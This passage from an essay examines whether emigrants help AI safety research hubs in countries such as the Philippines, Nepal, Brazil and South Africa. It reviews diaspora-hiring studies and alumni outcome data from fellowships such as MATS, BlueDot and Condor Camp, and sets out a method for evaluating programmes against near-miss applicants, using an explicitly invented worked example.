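Emigrants can also hire people at home. Ghani, Kerr and Stanton (2014), in *Diasporas and Outsourcing*, studied oDesk, a website where companies hired freelancers anywhere in the world for jobs such as programming and data entry. The site showed each worker's past jobs and wages, monitored the work and handled payment, so companies had little need for personal contacts.

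Even so, employers abroad with Indian names were 16% more likely than others to hire someone in India. The difference arose mainly in first contracts and lasted because employers tended to keep hiring from the country where they had first hired.

The overall effect was small. About 29% of contracts from the United States went to India, so a 16% increase would bring the share for Indian-named employers to about 34%. But those employers accounted for only 3.9% of American contracts, so by this rough calculation their preference sent India about two extra contracts in every thousand. Only 5.7% of Indian workers who completed three or more jobs had started with an employer of Indian origin abroad.

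The workers on these contracts earned normal wages, and inexperienced ones were no more likely to succeed on the site later. If the employers preferred India because they were better at spotting talent there, the beginners they picked should have been more productive, cheaper or more successful afterwards. Ghani and colleagues found none of these, so they lean towards thinking that the employers simply preferred working with Indians, or that other employers were reluctant to.

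They regard their estimate as a minimum for markets where it is harder to judge and pay a stranger. Research is one of those markets. An AI safety researcher who hires a remote assistant in Manila can't rely on a public record of hundreds of small jobs, so a compatriot's recommendation may matter more. Employers also tend to return to the same country, so an organiser who persuades one team to try a first hire may see more hires later. But the number of emigrants from any one emerging hub who have a research budget must be tiny. Organisers should also be careful about letting emigrants choose fellows, since familiarity with a country didn't make employers on oDesk better judges of its workers. Emigrants could suggest candidates, who would then take the same test as everyone else.

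An emigrant might help their home city more by persuading an organisation to expand there than by spending many hours on calls. According to the Cleveland Fed, Kerr and a Harvard colleague found evidence that multinationals with more researchers of a given ethnicity in the United States invest more in those researchers' home countries. A Filipino at a Berkeley non-profit, for example, could make the case for a small team in Manila and offer to lead it remotely at first.

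### Emigrants and remote mentors in AI safety

A few people who study abroad or work for foreign organisations already do sustained work for AI safety groups at home, such as Cecil Abungu at the ILINA Program and the FAR.AI researcher who managed research for Axiom Futures. Both had a defined role, so colleagues at home could expect regular work from them.

Most of the other documented contact is much lighter. Juan Felipe Ceron, a Colombian who works on alignment at OpenAI, closed the June 2026 research sprint in Bogotá with a talk by video link. Such a talk shows newcomers that someone from their country can get that kind of job, which may encourage them to train but may also encourage them to leave. It creates no joint work unless the speaker takes on a project afterwards. The three people who mentored teams online from Europe that weekend were more involved, and one of them also advised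 the organiser weekly, which is closer to a lasting tie than the talk was.

AI Safety Nepal, a new group, shows that a little outside help can do a lot but soon runs out. Tzu Kit Chan, an experienced organiser, mentored its founder for six hours, according to the group's funding appeal on Manifund. The group asked for about $5,500 to run a five-week course, and as much again for three months of mentoring on the three to five best projects. Chan's help seems to have come through the AI safety community rather than through any connection to Nepal.

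Remote fellowships provide far more mentoring. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for three-month, part-time projects. Its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects. Mentors can give two to ten hours a week, according to SPAR's website, or 26 to 130 hours over a project. Mentors have come from Redwood Research, METR, Google DeepMind and RAND, among others, according to its call for mentors. Someone in Kathmandu can take part without a visa or giving up a job.

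These programmes strengthen one argument for emigration but weaken another, that emigrants benefit their home country by mentoring its students. If a Canadian at METR can mentor a Nepali student as well as a Nepali at METR could, Nepal can get the mentoring without losing anyone. Emigrants make up for leaving only if they do something other mentors would not, such as teach in the local language, suggest a professor in Kathmandu who would supervise a thesis, or answer messages a stranger would ignore. SPAR organises its rounds around research projects, not national networks, so a mentor from Nepal may well end up with a student from Canada.

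Nobody seems to have counted how often emigrant mentors in AI safety take on people from their own country. SPAR could ask mentors and applicants where they grew up, then check whether mentors favour compatriots over similarly qualified applicants from elsewhere, much as Ghani and colleagues did for employers.

Emigrants can also spend a lot of time helping one another without helping anyone at home. *Foreign inventors in the US* therefore tests separately whether migrants from the same country cite each other and whether inventors in that country cite them. An organiser who wants to know whether a London alumni group helps people in Nairobi has to make the same distinction, counting joint papers with students in Nairobi, for example, but not monthly dinners in London.

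### When ties fade and what sustains them

Emigration from the newer members of the European Union weakened scientists' ties, but not every move does. Chinese scholars who moved internationally had 7.3% more collaborators than those who didn't, according to Batista and colleagues. In the Pacific countries that Gibson and McKenzie studied, research knowledge crossed borders mainly through returnees. That suggests contact from a distance replaces return less well in small places with few researchers than it did in India's software industry.

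India's diaspora was also unusually easy to stay in touch with. More than a third of Indian-born people in the United States in 2001 had arrived after 1996, and in one survey 53% of Indian Americans said they visited India at least once every two years. A Kenyan researcher on a temporary British visa, with less money and an expensive flight home, may visit much less often.

Return visits and return moves matter even when the number of people abroad stays the same. In the model that Agrawal and colleagues use, a share e of the researchers at home leaves each year, a share r of those abroad returns, and the total grows at a rate n. The share living abroad eventually settles at

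e / (e + r + n).

Suppose the number of a country's researchers, at home and abroad, grows by 5% a year. If 2% of those at home leave each year and 1% of those abroad return, a quarter end up abroad. The share is the same if 10% leave and 25% return each year, but then many people at home have recently worked abroad and know those who are still there. With the lower rates, most emigrants left long ago and few people at home have worked with them recently. An organiser who counts only how many alumni live abroad would not notice this difference.

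People who move abroad probably help colleagues at home more if they worked together before the move. Agrawal earlier found that knowledge from inventors who move flows disproportionately back to the places where they used to work. A fellow who spent three months on a project in Cape Town with two local colleagues can write to them from London, while a fellow who trained alone by video call has no such contacts. This favours training people in a group at home first, even if many of them later leave.

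Funded visits are the cheapest way to renew a tie. At the Cape Town fellowship's travel cost of about $1,000 a person, two-week visits home for five emigrants would cost roughly $5,000 plus accommodation. The visits would do more good if the emigrants worked on a project than if they gave a lecture. Visits can also go the other way. MARS, a part-time research programme, brings its teams to Cambridge for the first week, after which they work remotely with their mentors. Choudhury's finding on engineers' short trips to headquarters is weak evidence for such visits too.

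Shared projects give people a reason to talk every week, and SPAR allows mentors and mentees to extend their projects beyond three months. These projects usually end when somebody's job changes. If the emigrant's employer doesn't treat the project as part of their work, they have to fit it around family in the evenings, and a promotion or a new baby can end it without anyone deciding to stop.

A joint post removes that conflict, because the emigrant is paid to spend part of the week working for the home hub. It is also expensive. If a researcher in London or Berkeley earns $200,000, one day a week costs $40,000 a year, about what a full-time junior post in an emerging hub might cost. That is hard to justify if the emigrant only gives general advice. It could make sense when the hub has two or three junior researchers and nobody else to supervise them, since they might achieve little without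 the emigrant. A funder could pay for one year and renew the post only if the people at the hub want to keep it.

No study has compared these arrangements in AI safety. Most of the patents in the studies of India and of the communities Kerr examined date from before video calls were common. Cheap calls may have made it easier to maintain productive ties, or to keep up contact that produces nothing. The oDesk records suggest that shared origin still influences whom people choose to work with online, but they cover paid piecework rather than research.

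## Counting where alumni go and judging the result

Organisers can't tell whether local jobs or joint posts keep anyone in a hub unless they know where their alumni live and what they do. AI safety programmes publish a fair amount about alumni careers, but none of the main datasets reports which country each person lived in before the programme and where they live now.

### Alumni of the larger programmes

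Christopher Clay assembled the field's largest set of alumni records, according to Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). Clay went through more than 600 profiles, mostly on LinkedIn, of people who had been on nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and ERA. About 80% seemed to be working in AI safety. Clay extracted the data with AI tools, judged by eye which jobs counted, and calls the result a rough indication. Another estimate from the same data is that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, which is the nearest thing to a count of the drift into capabilities work that worried Araújo.

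Clay thinks the profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni. People who have left the field have less reason to mention an AI safety fellowship on LinkedIn, so the missing alumni are probably less likely to work in AI safety. If Clay found half of all alumni, the true share working in AI safety could be as low as 40%, if none of the missing alumni do, or as high as 90%, if all of them do. Both extremes are unlikely, but I expect the true share to be below 80%. The dataset could also help measure emigration if someone added where each person studied and where they live now, which LinkedIn profiles usually list.

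BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, avoided the problem of missing profiles by searching online for everyone it had offered a place on its 2022 AI alignment course and sending out a survey. It had accepted 342 of 450 applicants. Staff judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. By early 2024 they counted 123, or 36%.

Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. BlueDot credits the course with getting them there sooner, and thinks most of the other 20 would not be there without it. The course cost about £440 a student, or £150,000 in all. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 but £7,500 for each of the 20, so the cost per newcomer depends mostly on how many of them are attributed to the course.

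BlueDot could have searched for the 108 applicants without an offer in the same way. Some of them presumably found jobs in the field too, since it was growing quickly. The definition also seems generous, because 123 people would be more than a tenth of all staff at AI safety organisations in September 2025.

MATS has published more about its alumni's outcomes than any other fellowship. In its recruitment material, MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and it specifies in another notice that this figure covers people who finished before 2025. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together they make up 78%, but independent research can mean anything from a secure grant to a gap between jobs.

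The latest survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS warns that the survey attracts engaged and successful alumni, so the results are best read as an upper bound. They are also hard to interpret, because one table implies that 101 of the 106 respondents whose cohort MATS could identify worked at AI safety organisations, while the accompanying text gives a range of 50 to 80% or more. In one cohort of 18 people, the table lists 94% at safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, so the categories must overlap.

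Thirty-two respondents said MATS had helped them gain research or technical skills, 30 named a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV, connections and a reference would make it easier for someone from Manila to get a job in London, whatever they had learned.

MATS came closest to recording geography in a study of 36 people who continued their research for four months in 2024. About 45% worked in London, 11% in Berkeley and the rest remotely, mostly for visa or personal reasons. Sixteen answered a survey at the end, and between 30 and 50% of them raised worries about visas or location, such as the lack of a research community in India. Five months later MATS reached 18 of the 36, of whom eleven were working full-time on AI safety and three had no job. MATS did not report where the 36 had come from or where they lived by the end of the year.

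Other programmes publish less. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 of more than 200 fellows and gives their employers but not their countries. MATS admits in *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advert from September, that its view of its own impact is "more qualitative than it should be", though it directs tens of millions of dollars a year. The new analyst will track fellows' careers and research, and could record their countries with almost no extra work.

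### Condor Camp in Brazil and South Africa

Condor Camp, which has since closed, offers the most detailed results from emerging hubs. Its organisers followed up their third Brazilian cohort after six months and their second after twelve, and 70% of participants replied. According to Condor Camp, 4% held AI safety positions, 23% had done some research in the field and 25% were working on community building. About a third had shifted towards AI safety careers, and 47% found the camp very helpful for their careers.

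The organisers counted a place on SPAR, the part-time remote programme, as an AI safety position, so even the 4% includes people without a job in the field. They did not report where alumni were located. If the percentages refer to those who replied, the share doing community building could be between 18% and 48% of everyone invited to answer.

At the latest Brazilian camp, the organisers also asked participants how likely they were to have achieved similar outcomes without it, and 82% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely". This is weak evidence of a large effect, because participants can't observe what they would have done otherwise, and people who have just enjoyed a camp tend to rate it generously.

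The most promising local result is an interpretability class at FGV, a university in Rio de Janeiro. Two students wrote a handbook on the subject and started the class. If the university keeps it, the class can train people every year, even after both students have left Brazil.

The South African camp had 24 participants in November 2024 and cost about $61,000, or $2,500 a person. Eight participants applied for entry-level positions, such as Anthropic's fellowship. All eight passed the first screening, and two (8% of the camp) went further. Six people (25%) were building local groups, four at the University of the Witwatersrand and two at Stellenbosch. The organisers say these were the first AI safety groups at either university. Two participants had also worked on evaluations for the UK AI Security Institute through a Cape Town group.

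The number of participants who worried about their lack of knowledge fell from 15 before the week to eight after it, but the number who saw funding as a barrier doubled from five to ten. They may have learned how few employers in South Africa would pay them for this work, in which case a better camp would have made them more worried about funding.

These counts also don't quite match the camp's size of 24. The percentages imply 25 answers to the questions about barriers and 18 to one of the rating questions.

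### How little these figures can show

Two successes out of 24 is consistent with a wide range of underlying chances. An exact 95% interval contains every chance of success p that would not make the result very surprising. Its lower end is the p at which two or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the p at which two or fewer would:

In a sample of 24, the probability of seeing two or more cases is about 2.5% if the true rate is 1%, and the probability of seeing two or fewer is about 2.5% if the true rate is 27%.

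So the camp's chance of getting a participant that far could be anywhere from about 1%, which would mean the programme hardly ever works, to about 27%, which would be excellent. Five camps with the same result, ten successes out of 120 participants, would narrow the range to about 4 to 15%.

More participants wouldn't fix the other problems. Six months after a camp, many students haven't graduated, so it is too early to tell who will leave for a master's degree and who will return afterwards. Missing replies probably make the programme look better than it is. The worst problem is that there is no comparison group.

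Thomas-Walters, a professional programme evaluator who is new to AI safety, audited 17 of the field's talent programmes. None had published results for any comparison group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their main claim. LASR Labs' claim that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security appears only in recruitment posts. After the audit, ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps, published an assessment with a response rate and a cost per outcome, and said it would aim to follow up with rejected applicants for its next cohort.

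In the MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so a programme may be reporting the effect of its selection as the effect of its training. AI Safety Camp, a separate programme that runs research projects, has had an outside assessment. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated that 5 to 10% of participants plausibly became researchers who would otherwise not have joined the field, at $12,000 to $30,000 each. That figure can't be compared directly with MATS's 80%, because AI Safety Camp takes people at an earlier stage, but it does measure what a funder cares about, which is how many researchers the programme added.

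Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit that the programme's main goal is to get talented people into the field faster, which would be a benefit even if all of them would have entered it eventually. That is a fair point, and organisers can measure this speed by recording how long each person takes to find a first job. For a hub, though, getting people into jobs faster can mean that they leave sooner.

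### What to record, and about whom

A programme can track its alumni for decades. The Commonwealth Scholarship Commission (2016), which pays for people from Commonwealth countries to study in Britain, analysed more than 50 years of data on its scholars' careers, including whether they went home. Its later study, *Skills, Networks, and Development Impact* (2026), combined repeated surveys and administrative records with comparisons meant to show what would have happened without the scholarships. The Commission took nearly two decades to build the monitoring system behind that study, but a fellowship with ten people a year can track its alumni with little more than a spreadsheet.

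An organiser could record the following for each person.

| | At admission | After one, three and five years |
|---|---|---|
| Location | City of residence, citizenship, where they studied | City of residence, and any visa refusals since |
| Employer | Name and job title | The same, and who pays for the post |
| Topic | Share of working time spent on AI safety | The same, with capabilities work listed separately |
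| Home ties | Local post, current collaborators | Joint papers, students supervised, advice given and visits home in the past year |

One year is long enough to see alumni's first jobs, three years to see what they do after a master's degree, and five to see some of them return. Programmes are most likely to leave out the row on home ties, which is needed to tell exchange from emigration.

The organiser also needs the same information about people who didn't take part. The easiest to find are the applicants ranked just below the last person admitted, and they are a reasonable comparison because selection is noisy. MATS (2026) analysed its own admissions and found that application data explained between 8 and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS offered places to about 120 of its 2,200 applicants and put another 63 on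 a waiting list, so it already has a comparison group.

With enough applicants, researchers can also look for a jump in outcomes at the admission cut-off, as Del Carpio and colleagues did with Malaysia's tax break. Most AI safety cohorts are too small for that, so Thomas-Walters suggests pooling several programmes or simply comparing the two groups.

Some applicants who narrowly miss admission get in later. About 26% of MATS applicants in 2026 had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* The analyst should keep those who get in later in the near-miss group, because removing the most persistent people would make the rest look worse. The analyst can then correct for their participation as Clemens did with the visa lottery, by dividing the gap in outcomes between the admitted and near-miss groups by the gap in participation.

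A lottery would give a cleaner comparison, because admitted applicants still rank slightly higher than near-misses. Kidd objected that MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that admitting weaker people and waiting 6 to 18 months for results is not worth it when advanced AI may be only a few years away. The objection is strong for a whole MATS cohort but much weaker for a hub that has 15 suitable applicants for its last five places. A draw there would change the cohort's quality very little and would arguably be fairer than a ranking nobody fully trusts. The organisers would have to announce the draw before people applied.

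An organiser at ML4Good argued that a bootcamp may exist mainly for its best three participants, and that near-misses provide no evidence about them. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither has data on this. In a small hub, where one person may found the only employer, I would follow the top few individually and record what each did and what they would probably have done otherwise.

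To reduce bias, the organiser should publish the definitions of "AI safety work" and "home" before looking at any outcomes, and have someone classify the jobs without knowing who was admitted. Alumni and near-misses need the same search, since a programme that phones its alumni but only googles the near-misses will find more successes among its alumni. The application form should let applicants agree to follow-up. Paying 80 people $50 for each of three surveys would cost $12,000, less than training one fellow in Cape Town.

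The procedure doesn't work where nobody is turned away, as seems to have been the case at the Mexican sites of Apart Research's sprint. Organisers there could compare registrants who attended with those who didn't, but the two groups probably differ in commitment.

### An invented example with 40 fellows

The numbers here are made up. A programme in an emerging hub has admitted 40 fellows over four years and kept in touch with 40 near-misses. At admission, two people in each group were already doing AI safety work locally. Three years after each cohort, the organisers find this:

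| | Fellows | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety work abroad | 14 | 4 |
| AI safety work at home | 6 | 8 |
| Other work abroad | 4 | 4 |
| Other work at home | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

Suppose also that five of the fellows abroad and one of the near-misses abroad have finished joint work with colleagues at home in each of the past two years.

If p₁ is the share of fellows with some outcome and p₂ the share of near-misses, the estimated effect is p₁ − p₂, and an approximate 95% interval is

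(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/40 + p₂(1 − p₂)/40].

The result should please a funder who wants alumni to work abroad. The share doing AI safety work abroad is 35% among fellows and 10% among near-misses, a difference of 25 points (interval about 8 to 42), or ten additional people. At Cape Town's cost of $20,500 a fellow, each additional person would have cost $82,000, compared with about $59,000 if all 14 fellows doing AI safety work abroad were counted.

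A funder who paid for local work got no measurable gain. Fellows are 5 points less likely than near-misses to do AI safety work at home, with an interval from −22 to +12. The programme may have done slight harm or some good, but it almost certainly didn't produce a large gain. Local AI safety work tripled among fellows, from two people to six, but quadrupled among near-misses. Without the near-misses, the organisers could have reported only the tripling. With six of 40 fellows still doing the work at home, the hub would have to train nearly seven people for each one it wanted to keep.

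The effect on exchange is uncertain. Five fellows and one near-miss have kept up joint work, a difference of 10 percentage points. The interval runs from about −1 to +21 and is very rough because the counts are so small. An organiser could say they had delivered on a promise of four lasting partnerships, but not on a promise of a research community at home.

Eighteen of the 40 fellows went abroad, but so did eight applicants who narrowly missed selection, so the programme caused about ten departures. On balance, eight of those ten would otherwise have been doing other work at home, so the city lost more software engineers than safety researchers.

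Forty people in each group is just enough to give a study about an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10 to 35%, an effect as large as the one on jobs abroad. To have the same chance of detecting a rise in local work from 15 to 25%, it would need about 250 people in each group, or 25 cohorts of ten. No hub can supply that many alone, so programmes in Manila, Nairobi, Cape Town and Bogotá would have to use the same definitions and combine their records. However, an average over four cities can hide one that is doing well.

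Even a large pooled study could give a wrong estimate of the programme's effect on local employment if fellows and near-misses compete for the same jobs. Suppose the city has 14 AI safety jobs and would have had 14 without the programme. If fellows hold eight and near-misses hold six, the comparison shows a gain of two people, although the programme only changed who holds the jobs. The comparison can also understate the effect, because if a fellow founds an organisation and hires three near-misses, those jobs are counted in the near-misses' results. Organisers therefore need to count all the AI safety jobs in the city each year, as well as following individuals, and ask employers whom they would have hired if the fellow hadn't applied.
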